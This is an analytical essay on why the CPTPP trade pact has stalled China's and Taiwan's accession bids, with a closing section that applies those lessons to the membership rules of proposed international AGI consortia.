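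This is slightly encouraging for Taiwan, since it might not have to win over five governments separately. All five might shift if Beijing changed its attitude, which Taiwan can't control, or if the members could better protect each other from Beijing.

### Whoever joins first can block the other

The two bids also depend on each other, because whichever applicant joined first could veto the other. Jacques deLisle, a specialist in Chinese law and politics at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in *From WTO to CPTPP* (2022) that Taiwan applied before China had a seat, so it faces no formal Chinese veto today. He adds that Beijing already has considerable informal influence because it is a top trading partner of many members.

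Imagine, to simplify, that some members see the question as Japan does and others as Malaysia does. Compared with leaving both applicants outside, they might judge the alternatives like this:

| Outcome | Members that think like Japan | Members that think like Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan joins alone | Better | Worse |
| China joins alone | Worse | Better |
| Both join together | Worse, as long as China falls short of the rules | Better |

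Every alternative to keeping both China and Taiwan out leaves one group of members worse off than it is now, and one objection is enough to block it. The members can therefore end up admitting neither, even though each group would like to admit at least one applicant.

The members also lose little by waiting, because the harm from delay or failure falls almost entirely on the applicants. According to deLisle, a long-stalled application is a political snub to China, and a failed one may leave Taiwan more dependent on the Chinese market.

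The order of entry doesn't completely explain why Taiwan has no working group. A working group gives an applicant no veto, and the members could negotiate with Taiwan for years before deciding whether to admit it, as the GATT's members did in the 1990s. But talks with Taiwan might take only about two years, and the members would then have a finished deal and no respectable reason to delay it. A government that expects to reject Taiwan's bid will probably prefer not to start talks.

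Joint entry is the only option in the table that could become acceptable to everyone. If China met the rules, members that think like Japan might prefer joint entry to waiting, so Chinese reform could help Taiwan. China and Taiwan entered the WTO in roughly this way in 2001.

The WTO arrangement for admitting both China and Taiwan would be harder to repeat now. The United States was in effect the gatekeeper then, negotiating many of China's terms and backing Taiwan's entry as part of the wider deal. deLisle notes that the United States isn't a member of the CPTPP, and that Chinese official sources have said the WTO arrangement is no precedent. Stephens and Kucharski wrote in 2024 that Malaysia and Singapore publicly supported Taiwan but might not want to admit it without China. Malaysia endorsed Beijing's claim to Taiwan in 2025, which makes its support for Taiwan hard to believe now, but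 the preference for admitting both together may well remain.

### Other explanations for the delay

The members' most practical excuse is limited staff, and all of them seem to feel the strain. In 2025 they unanimously endorsed Vietnam's proposal for a support unit to ease it, according to Viet Nam News' *9th CPTPP Commission meeting endorses major outcomes*. But a staff shortage can't explain why Indonesia's later application moved ahead of Taiwan's.

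The members may pick the applicants that are worth most to them, but they can't be judging worth by market size, since they favoured Uruguay over Taiwan, whose economy is about ten times as large, and over China, whose economy is far larger than both. Michael Reilly's explanation, that the gains from trade with Taiwan don't justify the risk of Chinese retaliation, fits the record better. But that is still a political reason, because the risk has nothing to do with whether Taiwan meets the standard.

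The members may also prefer applicants whose bids they can finish quickly. Costa Rica and Uruguay, both small economies, fit this explanation. The United Arab Emirates, which bans trade unions, and Indonesia, which has a long list of unsettled regulations, fit it less well. The explanation covers all four if applicants also count as easy when no member objects to them, but that is the same as the political explanation.

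The best defence of the members' conduct is that they need to trust whoever they let in. Each member opens its market to a newcomer and gives it a say over future rules, and the agreement has no procedure for expelling anyone. If a majority could admit China over Japan's objection, Japan would have to grant treaty rights to a government it thought likely to cheat, and might become less committed to the agreement.

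Allison Carnegie, a political scientist at Columbia University, notes in *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations* (2024) that a rival can block an organization's business once it has joined, as critics accuse Hungary of doing in the European Union. A rival may also reform to get in and then backslide, when the other members have lost their main means of pressure. She also gives the opposite argument, that membership can build economic ties and habits of cooperation that make a rival easier to live with. People made both arguments about China and the WTO, and they still disagree about who was right.

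Considering politics in admission decisions isn't necessarily wrong. The narrower complaint against the CPTPP's members is that they invite applications on the basis of standards, then don't acknowledge when they decide on other grounds. Taiwan spent years changing its laws partly because of that invitation.

### How other clubs choose their members

Research on other organisations suggests that the CPTPP is fairly typical. Davis analysed more than 200 multilateral economic organisations, measuring a country's alignment with existing members by its alliances and by how similarly they voted at the United Nations. Closer alignment significantly raised the probability of membership, though trade ties also mattered. She argues that founders often keep entry rules vague so that they can favour friends and ask more of rivals. In *Members Only*, an interview with Davis, Genieser compares these organisations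 to golf clubs, with hidden rules and sponsors, rather than soccer teams that pick players on performance.

In *Joining the Club*, Davis and Wilf used a statistical method called a duration model to estimate what made countries join the GATT and the WTO sooner or later. They concluded that political ties, rather than the gains from trade cooperation, determine who joins. Carnegie also reports Davis's finding that rivals entered the WTO later and on harder terms.

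Competence and procedure also affect how long accession takes, so a long wait isn't proof of hostility. Applicants with more effective governments have tended to complete WTO accession faster, as one would expect if standards matter. In *The political economy of WTO accession*, Jones (2009) found that the time from application to entry had grown as the number of completed accessions rose. He also describes the WTO's accession process as much more detailed and legalistic than the GATT's.

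The CPTPP could slow down in a similar way, since every new member gets a veto. If all four applicants now in talks joined, the agreement would have sixteen members, and the 54 per cent chance in the earlier illustration would fall to 44 per cent.

Davis's theory fits China's bid better than Taiwan's. She expects a leading state or core group to admit its friends, and Taiwan is friendly with Japan, Britain and several others. Her measure can't capture this because it is based on UN votes, and Taiwan has no UN seat. But the CPTPP lost its leading state when the United States left, and the remaining members have different friends. Because they decide by consensus, a powerful friend helps an applicant much less than a lack of enemies does. The United Arab Emirates and Uruguay aren't especially close allies of most members, but apparently no member opposed their entry strongly enough to object.

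### Could better rules fix this?

People who want to improve the process have mostly tried to make it harder for members to do nothing. Any formal change would need consensus, just as admitting an applicant does, so a single member that prefers the current process could block it.

Published assessments would probably do the most to separate standards from politics. If the members had to state which rules Taiwan meets and which it doesn't, they couldn't use the Auckland Principles to disguise a political objection. A joint assessment would need everyone's agreement and might be very vague, but the 2019 decision doesn't stop a single member from publishing its own. Japan could examine Taiwan's laws, and China's, chapter by chapter and publish the results. Members that disagreed would then at least have to say where.

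Stephens and Kucharski argue that the existing rules already require a decision within a reasonable period, and that the members can't put it off forever. That is a generous reading, because the same rules let the Commission return to a request whenever it likes. Replacing "reasonable" with a deadline of twelve months would change little if nothing happened when the members missed it. It would help more if a working group formed automatically at the deadline unless a member objected in writing and gave its reasons. Each member would keep its veto but would have to identify itself when using it.

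Parallel talks are more promising, and the members have already moved in that direction. The 2019 decision allows the Commission to combine several applicants in one working group. Elms proposes going further, with a Dialogue Group open to every applicant. Under her plan for the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, the group would start on a fixed date and then admit no newcomers for a year or two. Negotiators on goods might meet one applicant on Monday and another on Tuesday, so each member could send one team for all the applicants.

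Her scheme has an advantage under the consensus rule, because members would have to agree only once to start talks with all the applicants, rather than once for each. Taiwan could also show what it would offer before anyone had to vote on its bid. Members could still veto an applicant when the Commission chose whom to promote to a working group, but by then everyone would have seen that applicant's offers. Members friendly to Beijing might notice this and object to the group itself, or ask to leave Taiwan out of it.

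To deal with the order of entry more directly, Stephens and Kucharski propose a provisional "strategic partnership", borrowed from ASEAN's practice, which the members would offer to China and Taiwan at the same time. Partners might attend some meetings as observers. Each would get a list of steps to complete, and the members would commit to admitting it once it met the terms. If China refused, Taiwan could still go ahead.

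The offer would spare members from choosing between China and Taiwan at the outset, and it would give both applicants something to work towards. But Taiwan would almost certainly finish its list first, and the members that fear Beijing would then have to decide on Taiwan's bid after having promised to admit it. That may be why members haven't taken up the idea.

Simultaneous entry would remove that problem, but Taiwan would have to wait for China to reform. The members would have to approve both sets of terms together and bring them into force on the same day, because otherwise whichever applicant joined first might hold up the other's ratification. The members could avoid the wait by instead making each applicant promise, as part of its terms of entry, not to block the other. Article 5 leaves the terms to the members and the applicant, so such a promise looks possible. Beijing would find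 it very hard to sign, since it would amount to accepting in advance that Taiwan could join.

The members could also make it easier to approve applicants by letting each member opt out of applying the agreement to a newcomer. When a new member joins the WTO, any existing member can declare that the WTO agreements won't apply between the two of them. Article 5 of the CPTPP contains no such clause. If it did, Malaysia could let Taiwan in without giving it any trade rights, and tell Beijing so. Japan could do the same with China. However, the agreement would apply less evenly across its members, and Beijing might still punish Malaysia for failing to object.

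## Would an AGI consortium that admits states by published standards work the same way?

Several researchers have proposed that a small group of governments build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together and later admit other states that accept the project's rules. An early proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), treated open membership as the main attraction, because states that would otherwise miss out on a technology race could influence the work and share its results, but conceded that inclusion might weaken security. No such consortium exists yet, but one would presumably publish standards for safety (how members test powerful models), security (how they stop others from stealing them) and oversight (who may inspect the work), and promise entry to any state that met them.

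Nobody seems to have published a comparison of CPTPP accession and the admission rules of AI institutions. Any lesson for an AGI consortium is therefore an inference from how twelve trade ministers behave, and the two cases differ in important ways.

### Who would decide?

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, contains the most concrete promise of entry. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Five of them are CPTPP members. The draft invites all other economies to join later, and names China and "Chinese Taipei" among them. A newcomer would buy a share of the project and agree not to train very large AI models (those requiring more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations) without the project's approval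 and oversight.

The draft reverses the CPTPP's default. An applicant willing to invest and follow the rules gets in unless members exclude it with two thirds of the votes. Votes depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent of them and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Later members could buy up to 23 per cent, and the last 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing.

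How open the consortium would be depends on which shares count towards the two-thirds vote needed to exclude an applicant. If all shares count, including those not yet bought, the nine founders together hold 67 per cent, barely more than two thirds, so almost any one of them could block an exclusion. But only the founders would hold shares at the start. If only their shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes, or 78 per cent, and could exclude any applicant by itself. According to Forethought's summary of the plan, two thirds of the founders must also agree, so the United States would need the support of five others. The draft treaty text omits this condition.

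The United States could also keep a state waiting by welcoming its application and then never selling it a share, much as the CPTPP's members have never set up a working group for Taiwan. Later members buy their shares in stages, and the timing of those sales isn't on the draft's list of major decisions, so it needs only a simple majority, which the United States holds alone.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from a Brussels think tank, proposes a research institution founded by European countries with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. New members would have to meet predetermined criteria, which might include democracy and the rule of law, and the existing members would then vote on admitting them. Decisions on expansion policy could require a supermajority of both the full members and the founders, with the founders setting the threshold. CERN,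 the physics laboratory, is stricter and admits new members only by unanimous vote.

Petropoulos and colleagues borrow one step from trade agreements. An existing member would act as each applicant's "champion" and main contact, as in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore founded. China applied to join that pact in November 2021, weeks after its CPTPP bid, and the members set up a working group on its application the following August. It probably helped that the pact's rules are lighter than the CPTPP's and that it had only three members then, none of which had a serious dispute with Beijing.

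Other proposals hardly deal with the question. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggests that the United States and its allies agree on safety rules, share AI's benefits and keep advanced chips from states that refuse to take part. Membership would be open to "most states that are willing to abide" by the package, but O'Keefe doesn't specify who would judge that willingness or whether members would have to be democracies.

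### Values tests and open doors

Existing AI bodies give some idea of which entry rules governments choose. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) used public documents to compare fifteen AI agreements and institutions. They recorded how each one admits members, for instance by shared values, capability or region, or openly to any state. They scored the breadth of its membership from 0 to 1, and its formal structure (a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership) from 0 to 5. Another score adds each body's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracts its emphasis on rights and safety.

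All four bodies that screen members by shared values scored −1.0 or −1.5, on the rights and safety side of the scale. The four open to any state scored zero or higher. WAICO, which China proposed in July 2025, tied with a statement by the BRICS countries for the highest score, +2.0, but got only one point out of five for machinery.

This pattern follows partly from the scoring method, because a body that stresses openness earns a higher score and is also more likely to let everyone join. The researchers, four of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, hadn't yet tested whether other people would score the documents the same way.

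They also predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, set no political conditions, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders tied it to shared democratic values. These predictions have mostly proved correct. Twenty-nine states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The list includes three CPTPP members (Malaysia, Vietnam and Brunei) and no G7 members. Only a few of the listed countries, such as Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, had also joined the Global Partnership.

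WAICO sets no standard of conduct and is open to any state, but Taiwan still can't join because China, the host, insists that Taiwan isn't a state. The CPTPP has thirty chapters of rules, but Taiwan is at least eligible for it, so WAICO excludes Taiwan more firmly.

The United States has tried a looser approach with Pax Silica, a group of governments that cooperate on AI supply chains. CEPA's *Pax Silica* argues that the group needs a clear definition of who qualifies. The group has grown quickly without one, and in June 2026 it was about to reach 22 signatories, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Kazakhstan, one of the newcomers, signed WAICO's agreement a month later. Governments evidently don't need published standards to form an AI group, and they don't all treat the American and Chinese groups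 as rivals.

### Would the CPTPP's obstacles reappear?

Some of the CPTPP's admission problems would probably be worse in an AGI consortium. CPTPP members apply the benchmarks only after they have all agreed to consider an applicant. Taiwan can at least reduce the effect of this by publishing its trade laws, which anyone can compare with the agreement. A state can't publish how it protects its AI models without helping thieves. To prove that it met a security standard, it would have to let inspectors in, and the founders would have to tell it fairly precisely what the inspectors were looking for. Whoever decided when inspections began would have a great deal of power over which states joined.

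Forethought's draft already includes a test of past conduct. Countries outside the project would get cheap access to its models and a share of the profits if they were in good standing. To qualify, they must verifiably not have trained oversized models without permission, and must not have engaged in "cyber attacks or other aggressive action" against members. The second condition is much easier to dispute than the first, which is close to a question of fact. Most of the proposed founders have accused China of cyber attacks, which China denies. The members would settle the matter by a two-thirds vote. Good standing isn't formally a condition of membership, but the founders would be very unlikely to admit a state they had just cut off from AI-related trade.

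*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human ability. Its Executive Council would have two founding members, the United States and China, and each could veto any active decision. If a similar council handled admissions to an AGI consortium, China could keep Taiwan out indefinitely.

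Taipei fears that China would block Taiwan from the CPTPP if it joined first. Forethought's voting rule mostly stops early entrants from blocking their rivals in this way. Even if China bought every share on offer, 23 per cent of the total, it couldn't exclude Taiwan without American votes.

A body that starts small can give early members a different advantage, because they can settle a good deal before other states join. WAICO's agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras, a professor of international law, points out that with three members the quorum would be two, and one vote in favour could carry a decision (Magliveras 2026).

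Delay would also do more harm to states applying to an AGI consortium. Taiwan has missed five years of lower tariffs while its CPTPP application has been pending, but it would start to get them if it joined next year. An AGI project might finish its work in less than five years. The founders could keep their promise to admit qualified states, but so slowly that membership was worth nothing by the time those states joined.

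### China and Taiwan apply in the same week

Suppose the nine founders set up the project on Forethought's terms and publish their standards. China and "Chinese Taipei" both apply in the first week. Both are eligible because the draft invites economies as well as states.

An AGI consortium's founders would need Taiwan more than the CPTPP's members do. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes 90 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, by O'Keefe's 2024 count, and an AGI project would find it hard to do without them. The CPTPP's members can manage without better access to Taiwan's market.

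The founders could sign supply contracts with TSMC without admitting Taiwan or giving it a vote. Forethought proposes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founders because the chip industry depends on them, but it leaves out Taiwan to improve the chances that China will join. Its draft makes the right to buy the most advanced chips a benefit of membership, so Taiwan could end up making chips that it had no guaranteed right to buy.

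Taiwan's government could threaten to hold back chips, but the threat wouldn't be very convincing, because TSMC can't make them without Dutch machines and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence.

The security standard might hurt Taiwan too. The CPTPP's benchmarks don't cover the risk that an applicant will be invaded. A consortium that stored sensitive technology in Taiwan would have to assess that risk, and would also want to know how many Chinese spies were working there. An honest inspector could give Taiwan a lower score because of dangers Beijing had created. Beijing could therefore hurt Taiwan's bid directly, whereas in the CPTPP it has to intimidate the members.

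China would face the opposite problem. Its companies can clearly do the work, but it would have to open its data centres to foreign inspectors and accept limits on its largest training runs. If it agreed and satisfied the inspectors, the United States might still want to keep it out. If both voting conditions apply, the United States would need five other founders on its side. Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia would probably agree. Germany, South Korea and New Zealand sell a lot to China and might hesitate. If none of those three joined, the outcome would depend on the Netherlands.

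Taiwan's application would depend on whether the founders still hoped to bring China in, so its own compliance with the published standards would matter less than it should. The founders would have a reason to keep Taiwan waiting as long as they had that hope, and Taiwan's chances would improve a lot if they gave up on China.

The founders could also influence the result by their choice of standard, before anybody applied. For the international AI summits, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, recommend a core group chosen by published criteria, such as national AI capability and jurisdiction over leading developers. That is a sensible way to get the right people into a room, but it would sort these two applicants very differently from a values test:

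| Entry test | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Shared democratic values | Fails | Passes |
| Advanced AI capability | Passes | Doubtful: it makes the chips but has no leading AI developer |
| Being a state | Passes | Fails, for most governments |
| Accepting the rules and inspections | Doubtful | Probably passes |

Officials could apply any of these published standards honestly, but a government that already preferred one applicant would know to argue for the standard that favored that applicant.

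### How AI differs from trade

Parts of an AI standard should be easier to check than the CPTPP's standards, which require officials to judge whether an applicant's offer is "commercially meaningful". A limit on the computing used to train a model is a number, and the biggest training runs need huge quantities of chips and electricity, which are hard to hide.

Researchers don't yet agree on what would make a very capable model safe, so founders might publish a standard they couldn't meet themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists technology for verifying international agreements among the things such a project would still have to develop. O'Keefe is also unsure whether states could monitor one another at an acceptable cost, and notes that nuclear inspections took decades to mature. Without a reliable test, members would have to decide based on whether they trusted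 the applicant, and politics would influence that judgment most easily.

Admitting the wrong state would also be harder to undo. If China joined the CPTPP and cheated, Japan could eventually put its tariffs back up. But Abecassis, Barry and colleagues write in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) that leading AI developers protect their methods mainly as trade secrets. A consortium could not take those secrets back from a member that cheated. A departing member could also copy a trained model, which is a file of numbers called weights. O'Keefe warns that a state might take its share of the benefits, including weights, and then defect. Petropoulos and colleagues want clear rules for expelling members, which the CPTPP lacks. Expulsion would stop a member from learning anything new, but the member would keep the secrets and weights it already had.

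Excluding China would also be riskier than it is in the CPTPP. China still trades with CPTPP members while it waits to join, but if it were left out of an AGI consortium it could build a rival system, perhaps hastily and with less care. Abecassis and colleagues put China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 15 per cent in late 2025, against 75 per cent for the United States and 5 per cent for the European Union. O'Keefe thinks China would seriously weaken his own scheme if it succeeded in making its own advanced chips and remained outside.

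So the founders would have a motive to admit China that the CPTPP's members don't have, and it has nothing to do with whether China meets the standard. They might bend the rules for China because they feared it would build a rival AGI. They wouldn't have that reason to bend them for Taiwan, which couldn't credibly threaten to build one.

The penalty for staying outside could also be severe. Forethought's proposal would bar countries that are not in good standing from AI-related trade, and the draft treaty against superintelligence would deny AI chips to every state that hasn't joined. If members of such a body refused a qualified applicant for political reasons, they would then be penalizing it for not being a member.

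### Could the rules limit political choice?

**Independent certification** would separate judging whether an applicant qualifies from deciding whether to admit it. O'Keefe suggests two models for checking members, and a consortium could use either on applicants. A central body could send inspectors, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Or members could assess one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Professional inspectors seem the better choice, because a panel of members would bring their own disputes into the assessment. But inspectors can only count chips and examine locks. They can't certify that a government will behave well in ten years.

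A duty to give reasons by a deadline would be harder to enforce than in the CPTPP, because some reasons would come from intelligence agencies and the founders would refuse to publish them. The founders might show these reasons to a small panel with security clearance, which could at least confirm that the objection was about security. Forethought's presumption in favour of willing applicants would probably help more than a deadline, though it would work better with a fixed date for selling the shares.

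Majority voting would end the single-member veto. If admission required approval from two thirds of nine founders with equal votes, blocking an applicant would take four objectors instead of one. If votes were weighted as in Forethought's draft, admission would depend mostly on American approval.

Founders still have a serious argument for keeping their vetoes. Each would be sharing secrets it couldn't take back, and a founder that lost a vote on admitting a hostile state might withhold its best work or leave. If the United States left, there might be no project. A small, like-minded group also decides faster, which Abecassis and colleagues consider important because long searches for consensus have slowed earlier joint projects. However, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that clubs of aligned countries may find it harder to enlist others later.

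The security argument is very strong for access to the most sensitive work and much weaker for everything else. A state can be a member without holding the model. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights, if that proves technically feasible, and dividing them among the founders so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a lower tier of partial members that could use models over the internet and join in less sensitive research but not vote.

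A consortium could combine these ideas. Any applicant would have a right to an inspection within a fixed time, and passing would bring partial membership unless a large majority of members objected. Founders would keep a veto over entry to the inner tier, where the secrets are kept. They could still refuse an applicant for political reasons, but only after the inspectors had reported, and an applicant that passed would usually have partial membership in the meantime.

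Partial membership would remove the race between China and Taiwan to enter first, since a partial member has no vote to use against a rival. Taiwan would probably accept, because it has few other international groups to join and would benefit greatly from secure access to advanced AI. China might object to sitting beside Taiwan even in the outer tier, and it has less to gain because it could spend the same money on its own models.
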